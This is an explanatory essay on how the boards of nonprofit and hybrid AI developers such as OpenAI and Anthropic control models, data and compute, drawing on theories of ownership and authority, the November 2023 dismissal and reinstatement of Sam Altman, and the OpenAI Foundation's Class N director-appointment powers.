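# Board control of models, data and compute in nonprofit and hybrid AI organisations

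## The organisations, their boards and the assets at stake

Most developers of artificial intelligence answer to their investors, but a few answer, at least formally, to a public purpose. Some of these are nonprofits, and others are hybrids, meaning for-profit companies in which a nonprofit or a trust holds governance powers to protect a mission. The best-known hybrids are OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In both, a body that exists for the mission chooses all or most of the company's directors. This arrangement is meant to let someone put safety or public benefit ahead of profit when the two conflict. Whether anyone can do so in practice depends on how much control the board has over the company's models, data and computing power.

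### Boards and legal forms

A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and sets policy, while the executives run the business from day to day. Directors have legal duties, called fiduciary duties, to act with loyalty and care toward the organisation and its purpose. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and expect them to make money.

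A nonprofit has no stockholders. It may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but nobody can take the surplus as profit, and its assets must keep serving the purpose in its founding documents. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that Delaware courts have treated a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. Under federal tax law, if the charity closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. A charity may sell what it owns, but only at fair market value, and the proceeds remain charitable assets.

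Nonprofits have no owners to oversee their directors, so in the United States that job falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in that state, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have a great deal of discretion because the law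 does not specify how much weight each interest should get. In an ordinary PBC, the stockholders still elect the directors.

Anthropic therefore added a purpose trust. Trustees ordinarily hold property for particular people, but in a purpose trust they hold it to advance an aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that carries votes for directors but no right to any money. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents this trust as the company's main innovation on the basic PBC form.

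### The three assets

The first asset is the model and related intellectual property. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, even without its developer's permission. Know-how is also valuable, because a developer that loses its weights but keeps its methods can train again. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, treats this know-how as a separate item called "research IP", meaning "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

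Data includes the text, images, code and recordings that a developer uses to train its models, and the records created when users type questions or upload files. Much of this material comes from outsiders, who may have rights in it or have received promises about its use.

The third asset is compute, which includes the chips, data centres and rented cloud capacity used to train and run the models. It is the most expensive of the three and the one AI developers are least likely to own outright. As part of its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

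A board that controls none of its organisation's models, data or compute has little power to govern. It can adopt a safety policy and dismiss an executive. But if a separate company holds the weights, runs the servers and decides what to train next, a board resolution to withhold a dangerous model has no effect unless that company chooses to comply or is legally required to. The assets are also difficult to control for different reasons. A model file can be transferred out in minutes, data comes with obligations to other people, and a cloud contract may commit an organisation to payments for years after the directors who approved it have left.

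### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has changed its form more often than any comparable developer, and the need for compute explains most of the changes.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In its founding announcement, it promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The certificate of incorporation committed the nonprofit to developing AI technology that would benefit the public, and to making it open source "when applicable". Control was simple at this stage because a single organisation, governed by one board, employed the researchers and held what they made.

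In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would now need to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, and that it had created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and those with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

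Under the changes announced in 2019, most of the staff also became employees of the company, which took over the nonprofit's research programme. The nonprofit kept its governing role, some educational programmes and its policy initiatives. From then on, its board governed AI development through other legal entities.

OpenAI's board exercised control through a chain of several entities. Aprill and colleagues described this chain as it stood at the end of 2023, and *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) described much the same one shortly before it ended.

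| Entity | Who had a stake in it | How the nonprofit's board controlled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Nobody | Directly |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit alone | As its only owner |
| A holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | Through OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company | The holding company, with Microsoft as minority owner | Through OpenAI GP LLC |

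The nonprofit controlled both the holding company and OpenAI Global through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. Aprill and colleagues describe the holding company as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money without managing it. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner. It also managed OpenAI Global, a limited liability company, which can hand its management to a manager under an agreement.

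The board controlled the operating company through its manager, OpenAI GP LLC, rather than through majority ownership. Aprill and colleagues inferred from the nonprofit's tax filings that its interest in the company was 50 percent or less, and they put Microsoft's at 49 percent. To withhold a model, the board could instruct the company through OpenAI GP LLC, and OpenAI's published structure showed no second board between them. Investors had notice of this arrangement. The operating agreement stated that the company might never make a profit, and that investors would be wise to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

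Aprill and colleagues thought the design was careful and compared it to wearing both a belt and suspenders. But they were writing just after the board had dismissed Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him, and they warned that no structure would protect the charitable purpose if the directors failed in their duties.

The third step was a plan that OpenAI later gave up. Late in 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, which, as The Fletcher School recounts, would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit business without caps on returns. In December 2024 the board argued for turning the company into a PBC in a post subtitled "A stronger non-profit supported by the for-profit's success" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would survive but, as Fortune (2024) reported, would no longer have a controlling role. In effect, it would have exchanged its authority over AI development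 for a large endowment.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, as soon as news of the idea appeared. Musk, by then a competitor, was suing OpenAI. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation petitioned California's attorney general, arguing that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. On 5 May the board dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) announced that the company would still become a PBC but that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision the board attributed to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The need for capital that had prompted the plan remained. Altman told employees in the same post that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

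The recapitalisation, which reorganised shareholdings and rights, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held 47 percent. The recapitalisation removed the caps on returns and instead gave the Foundation ordinary equity and a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI had not published how many shares the warrant would bring. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity and share rights together were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion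 in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

In a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI made commitments about its governance, and the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charitable assets in that state, agreed in return not to object to the recapitalisation. Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which Jennings announced the next day, rests on largely overlapping commitments. Both states were involved because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. The person who signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the for-profit entities, which shows how closely the two halves of OpenAI are intertwined.

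The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, a separate class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors. Its equity stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's and would not give it control on its own. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the company's board. This matters to investors now because OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

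The new board may be the larger change in how the assets are controlled. Before October 2025, the nonprofit managed the operating company through OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI Group now has its own directors, who have separate legal duties, and the Foundation governs the company mostly by choosing them. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, so the separation between the two was mainly legal at first.

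### Anthropic and the plain nonprofits

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a PBC and was never a nonprofit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic completed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

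The plain nonprofits are far smaller. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, releases open models along with their training data and code. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteer researchers and also publishes models and datasets. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, researches AI systems that would be safe by design. None of the three has stockholders with a claim on its models, but all three need a source of compute.

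### The question

People who have followed OpenAI closely disagree about how much control its nonprofit has over the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), when the recapitalisation closed, that OpenAI kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That does not establish his conclusion, because a board that never overrules a company may lack the power to do so or may agree with it, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Taylor's claim only compares OpenAI with other AI developers, and a structure could be the strongest in the industry and still be too weak.

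Both men were speaking of control over a company. A company's directors can change while its weights remain on another firm's servers, its users hold it to earlier promises about their data, and its cloud contracts stay in force. The narrower question for each of these organisations is therefore whether its board's legal powers extend to the models, the data and the compute.

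## Formal and effective control, and the test of November 2023

A board has formal control of an asset when it has the legal right to make decisions about it. It has effective control when it can also get those decisions carried out. A board can have formal control without effective control if another firm holds the asset, if the directors do not know what is happening to it, or if the people who make it useful can leave. Economists have studied this gap since the 1980s, mostly with factories and machines in mind, and their theories help explain what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

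### Ownership and the gaps in contracts

No contract can cover every situation that might arise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, build a theory of the firm on this fact. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher then learns that a second run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

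The printer will probably agree for an extra payment. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides can renegotiate once the unforeseen situation arises, so a worthwhile second run goes ahead whoever owns the press, but ownership changes how they divide the gain. Each side anticipates that division when deciding how much effort to put into the relationship beforehand, so moving residual rights from one side to the other strengthens the recipient's incentive and weakens the other side's.

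Grossman and Hart's model does not fit a nonprofit board well. They assume that both sides want a larger share of the gains and can strike a bargain. A board that wants to withhold a dangerous AI model may not accept any price for releasing it. Such a board cares most about who gets to decide if the bargaining fails.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership of an asset to the power to exclude others from using it. This power also gives the owner some control over people, because workers who need the asset have a reason to please whoever can exclude them from it.

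They illustrate the point with a yacht. A chef can learn a cuisine at a cost of 100. The skill will be worth 240 to a tycoon, who is the only possible customer, and the chef can use it only on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the gain, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because another skipper is easy to find. He then expects half, or 120, and does learn it. The chef's decision depends on who owns the yacht, even though he owns nothing in either case.

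In another version, Hart and Moore divide the yacht into a hull and a galley, each useless without the other, and show that giving them to two different owners makes everyone's incentives worse or leaves them unchanged. Model weights and compute are a similar pair, and an AI developer that owns its weights but rents its compute has split them. The comparison fails in one respect, because only one crew can sail a yacht at a time, whereas two companies can run copies of the same model at once. The owner of a data centre can lock a developer out of it, but the developer has no such power over anyone who already holds a copy of the model on their own machines.

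Hart and Moore also distinguish the right to control an asset from the right to its profits. The two rights often go together but do not have to, so the OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and still appoint the company's directors.

### Information and people

An owner may still know very little about the company. Grossman and Hart assume that buying a company does not in itself give the buyer new information, since a customer could also negotiate a right to audit an independent supplier. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a theory centred on information, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions.

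In their model a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the management, choose among projects that look identical at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Learning costs both of them effort. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The principal's expected payoff is

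*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *α* · *B* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, *α* is the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The agent gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) · *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's managers are informed 90 percent of the time and its board 10 percent. The managers then effectively make 81 percent of the decisions and the board makes 10 percent, although the board has the formal right to make all of them. In the remaining 9 percent of cases, neither knows enough to act.

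Aghion and Tirole find that managers gain real authority when their superiors have too much to oversee, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors share the power to intervene. In one of their examples, directors first look into a company's affairs when they receive the annual report, and by then they have too little time to do anything but approve it. Their basic model leaves out resignations, because the principal's choices never leave the agent worse off on average than doing nothing would. They note that quitting becomes relevant if the principal's preferred choice would leave the agent much worse off.

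Resignations are central to the theory in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001). Investors who disliked the direction of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors kept their legal rights, but the business was now much smaller.

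Rajan and Zingales explain this by arguing that power comes from any scarce resource that production depends on, including a person's talent. Saatchi's colleagues and clients had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, so his talent gave him control over theirs. Their earlier paper, *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), had proposed that a firm can create power by regulating access to a critical resource, and that this can work better than handing out ownership. They thought directors in firms like Saatchi's should not only appoint top managers and set their pay but also decide who reports to whom and who sees which clients, because these arrangements determine whom people come to depend on. In an AI company, the comparable decisions would include who has access to the weights and who allocates compute.

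### Five questions to ask of any asset

These theories suggest five questions about a model, a dataset or a computing cluster:

1. Who holds title to it?
2. Who may decide what happens to it, including in situations that no contract covers?
3. Who can physically run it or copy it?
4. Who knows what is being done with it?
5. Who can stop it, whether by giving an order, cutting off access or walking out?

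A hybrid organisation can separate title to an asset from the right to make decisions about it, which Grossman and Hart treat as nearly the same thing. One body may own the asset, while another may appoint or instruct the people who manage it.

Suppose a nonprofit's subsidiary has trained a model and owns the weights. It keeps them on a cluster rented from a cloud company, which also has a licence to use the model in its own products and keeps a copy for that purpose.

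| | The subsidiary's copy | The landlord's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | The subsidiary owns the model | The subsidiary owns the model, and the landlord has a licence |
| Right to decide | The subsidiary's managers, under the nonprofit's direction | The landlord, within the terms of the licence |
| Running and copying | The subsidiary's engineers, and any of the landlord's staff who can get into the servers | The landlord |
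| Knowledge of use | Mainly the subsidiary | Mainly the landlord |
| Power to stop | The nonprofit by order, the engineers by refusing to work, the landlord by cutting off the servers | The landlord, or a court if the landlord breaches the licence |

Suppose the nonprofit's board decides that the model is dangerous and orders its withdrawal. The subsidiary removes the model from its own products, but the landlord can keep selling it because the subsidiary granted the landlord that right in a licence with no exception for danger. The subsidiary still decides about any uses the licence does not cover. But gaps in the rental contract favour the landlord. If the subsidiary needs extra capacity for urgent safety tests and the contract does not promise it, the decision belongs to the landlord as owner of the machines, as it did to the owner of the printing press.

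The landlord can also switch off the subsidiary's servers. That might breach the rental contract, but a court might take months to award damages, and the model would be unavailable in the meantime. The landlord can therefore stop both copies, while the board can stop only one.

Moving title to the model from the subsidiary to the nonprofit would help somewhat, because the subsidiary's managers could no longer sell the model or license it to others on their own authority. But the same company would still own the machines, and its staff would still know more than the board about how they were using their copy.

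### Five days in November

OpenAI's position in 2023 was close to this example. The nonprofit's board governed the operating company through OpenAI GP LLC, while Microsoft supplied the servers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Much of the evidence about what followed comes from testimony and exhibits in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, held in Oakland in spring 2026.

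The directors had lacked information for some time. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, the Daily Journal reported. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

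The complaints that led the board to act came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reportedly gave him screenshots and other material that went into a 52-page memo to the board (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*).

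On Thursday 16 November, directors Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the decision on Friday and said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also left. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was told of the change in a call that day, but nobody had consulted him. Microsoft said in a statement that it would keep working with OpenAI under Murati.

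Over the weekend, hundreds of employees campaigned online for Altman's return, and he discussed terms with the board. On Sunday the directors issued a statement standing by their decision to dismiss him and saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign it, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati's account of the directors' view, in messages to Altman that the court saw, was that they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of advanced AI.

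Early on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned, and the number soon passed 750, most of the company. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever also signed, although four days earlier he had helped decide to remove Altman. The board had now lost the support of the two executives who had supplied much of its case, including Murati, its first choice to run the company.

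Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What Microsoft had

While the outcome was still open, Nadella told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". If OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft could continue the work by itself, he said, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He also said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that its engineers built the infrastructure and tools that OpenAI used. He had no relationship with the nonprofit's board and knew only one of its members. The same day he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", which Fortune (2023) took as a sign that Microsoft would want a larger part in OpenAI's governance.

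These remarks are good evidence of what Microsoft wanted people to believe. Nadella had customers to reassure, and sounding confident would help him in the negotiations. In his 2026 testimony, he was less confident about Microsoft's independence. He said that by investing in OpenAI, Microsoft had been "outsourcing" much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had gone without. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Microsoft would have had little reason to offer so much for OpenAI's staff if it already had everything it needed.

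Nadella told the court that he also made the job offers because he feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. When Musk's lawyer asked him about the "above them" remark, he said he had been talking about the technology. If OpenAI had collapsed, he said, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development.

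The trial also showed how Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors. Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about possible candidates. He objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He testified that the board could have ignored him. It had the formal right to do so, but its members knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers. Musk's lawyer suggested that Microsoft had played a larger role and pressed Altman on his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of a new one. Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement.

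### Why the board gave way

One explanation is that the board had the right to decide but not the assets to back its decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and to direct the company.
2. OpenAI could not go on developing advanced models without its researchers and a great deal of compute.
3. The researchers were free to leave, and most of the staff had threatened to.
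4. Microsoft owned the compute, had rights to OpenAI's technology and had offered everyone a job.
5. If the board had held out, much of the same work would therefore have continued at Microsoft, outside the board's authority.
6. The board's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it could do little about that with a company that had lost its researchers.

The board's legal right to dismiss Altman is the least doubtful point. He did lose his job on Friday, and Microsoft initially said it would work with his replacement. Sutskever testified that the effect of compute on AI was the difference between an ant and a cat, and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

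The premise about staff is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, especially when most colleagues have signed, and the board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat. The last premise is also open to challenge. Campbell, a witness at the trial, agreed that commercial AI products required a lot of compute, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to the Piedmont Exedra. On that view, the board could have let the staff go and kept a much smaller organisation for research or safety. But it would have given up its influence over the most capable models, which was the main reason for having a nonprofit board in charge of OpenAI.

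Other explanations give less weight to assets and more to the directors' mistakes. The directors published almost nothing about their reasons. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city". He had told Swisher at the time that no director had raised any concern about Altman with him. The employees' letter also attacked the board's process. If the staff had read the 52-page memo, or known where much of its material came from, fewer might have signed.

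The directors also lacked a successor who would defend their decision. According to Toner's testimony, Murati told them she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team that her complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati instead waited to see how others would react, and didn't realise how much their reaction depended on her.

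Employees also had money at stake. They held equity but had few chances to sell it, and outside investors responded to Altman's removal by pulling out of planned purchases of employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, presents this as a reason for the revolt. In February 2024, after Altman had returned, employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300 percent, but those two figures give a rise of about 176 percent.

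These explanations are compatible with the argument about assets. Poor communication and the share sale help to explain why employees wanted Altman back, while Microsoft's servers, licence and job offers explain why they could threaten to leave at little risk to their careers. All these causes were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from a single episode which was decisive. A board equally dependent on Microsoft might have won if it had explained its decision better and chosen a loyal successor to Altman, and even a board with its own data centre might still have lost most of its researchers.

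The episode shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to control a company. It is weaker evidence about control over models, because the board never tried to withhold one. An order to withhold a model, with reasons that engineers could check, might have divided the staff instead of uniting them against the board. OpenAI has also changed its structure since then, so the result does not necessarily apply to the OpenAI Foundation and its powers over OpenAI Group.

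### Amoral drift

The Harvard Law Review chapter places these events in a longer process of "amoral drift", a term it credits to the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who had each helped to develop the theories of control described above. Their paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* uses the term for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time, because their boards fear a takeover and wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

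The takeover threat works through small shareholders. A bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by polluting more can offer a high price for its shares. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because one small holding will not decide the outcome and the shareholder does not feel responsible for it. The directors can foresee this, so to keep control they adopt the polluting strategy themselves before any bidder appears.

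None of this applied to OpenAI in 2023. It had no publicly traded shares, and no bidder could take over a nonprofit's board by buying stock. The chapter therefore keeps the predicted outcome but proposes a different cause. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor can complain or sell, but engineers and a cloud provider can cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. The chapter quotes an earlier remark by Altman that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. On this account, the drift was well advanced before November 2023, and the board discovered its weakness only when it tried to act.

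The chapter presents its account of the board's reasoning as speculation. It also gives a reason to doubt that equity was essential. People paid only in salary prefer a stable company, as do suppliers who are owed money. Dismissing a popular chief executive without warning threatened OpenAI's stability, so employees with no shares might have opposed it too. Equity probably made employees more determined, but OpenAI would have depended on their skills even without it.

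This matters for the remedies the chapter considers. One is to tie part of employees' equity to safety results. The chapter prefers to have an outside referee measure those results, since the board may itself have drifted from the mission. Such awards typically pay out after about three years, but some of the harm from an AI system could appear much later. Another is to borrow from investors who accept a lower return as long as the company keeps to its mission, and to use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The chapter doubts that enough such investors exist. Even if they did, paying Microsoft in cash would have left it in possession of the servers.

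The original version of Hart and Zingales's argument is relevant to any hybrid whose shares trade on a stock market. A bidder who bought most of the shares in Anthropic or OpenAI still could not appoint most of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation hold that right. But special voting stock does not prevent directors from believing that they owe stockholders the highest possible return. That belief would be mistaken in a PBC, but Hart and Zingales argued that mistaken beliefs about directors' duties can also change what a company does.

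## The power to choose directors

A body that exists for a mission can choose a company's directors, and so influence what happens to the company's model without owning the model or the machines that run it. The directors appoint the chief executive and vote on the largest transactions, and the executives decide who may use or copy the model. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both rely mainly on the power to choose directors.

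A mission body has less control when it chooses the directors than when it makes the decisions itself. Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit could instruct the operating company through the company's manager, OpenAI GP LLC. Corporate directors don't take such instructions, because they have their own fiduciary duties and must use their own judgment, whoever appointed them. A mission body that dislikes a decision therefore has to persuade the directors or replace them.

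The mission body may be able to influence directors without replacing them, because directors who want to keep their seats will avoid decisions that could get them removed. But the mission body has to learn of such decisions in time and be willing to act. The threat of removal is also weaker if someone else can remove directors for siding with the mission body too often.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

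Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds its Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or create most other kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors, so it cannot easily dilute the Foundation's power by issuing new shares.

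The memorandum also gives the Foundation a power to remove directors, but does not call this power "sole". This is because the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

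Shareholders would have found this difficult at the time of the recapitalisation. Assuming one vote per share, those other than the Foundation held 74 percent of the votes and would have needed about nine-tenths of them to reach two-thirds of the total. They could not have done so without Microsoft, which held about 27 percent.

The Foundation's ability to protect the directors it appoints shrinks with its equity stake. Selling new shares in a stock market listing would dilute the stake, and the Foundation may sell shares to pay for its grants. If the stake fell to 15 percent, the other holders would need about 78 percent of their own votes. If the Foundation sold the entire stake, it would have no votes to protect those directors.

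If shareholders succeeded in removing directors, the Foundation would fill the vacancies. It could appoint people with the same views, and the shareholders would have to start again. Removal would therefore be a poor way to take over the board. The threat of removal could still influence individual directors, who would know that the largest investors might be able to remove them.

### The overlap between OpenAI's boards

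The main criticism of this arrangement is that the members of the Foundation's board mostly appoint themselves as the company's directors. According to the campaign site OpenAI Report Card, the Foundation's board has 11 members. All but two also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026.

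When the recapitalisation closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards. The California Attorney General required that, within a year, at least one other director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each of them on both boards. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline.

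Christiano's appointment clearly meets the condition the Delaware Department of Justice announced, that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. But a newcomer who had no part in the company's earlier decisions is probably a better check on it than a long-serving director who gave up one of two seats.

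Not For Private Gain argued that directors who sit on both boards have divided loyalties, and that even well-informed people acting in good faith would struggle to keep the two roles apart. If most of them became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as nonprofit control, though it would still protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid.

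Two other terms of the memorandum address conflicts of interest, but neither prevents directors from sitting on both boards. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this test, and a director who sits on both boards can meet it. Directors with two seats must also take annual training on the duties attached to each, including when to put the Foundation first. The company's chief compliance officer, who is an employee of the company, provides this training together with outside lawyers.

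OpenAI easily meets the independence requirement under a narrow definition, because Sam Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) still rated it "potentially noncompliant", because most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector. Vélez and Vince, for example, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The reply to the criticism is that the directors' legal duties depend on which board they are acting for. When they meet as the Foundation's board, they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A director who protected the company's profits at the mission's expense would breach those duties, and state attorneys general could intervene. On safety and security issues, the company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, so the two roles should lead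 them to the same decision.

This reply is more convincing for an obvious safety problem than for matters such as lobbying, pricing or the choice of business partners, where the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. The same nine people might approve a profitable deal as company directors and then have to consider, as Foundation directors, whether to dismiss themselves for it. The law allows them to reach different conclusions in the two roles, but most people are reluctant to find fault with their own decisions.

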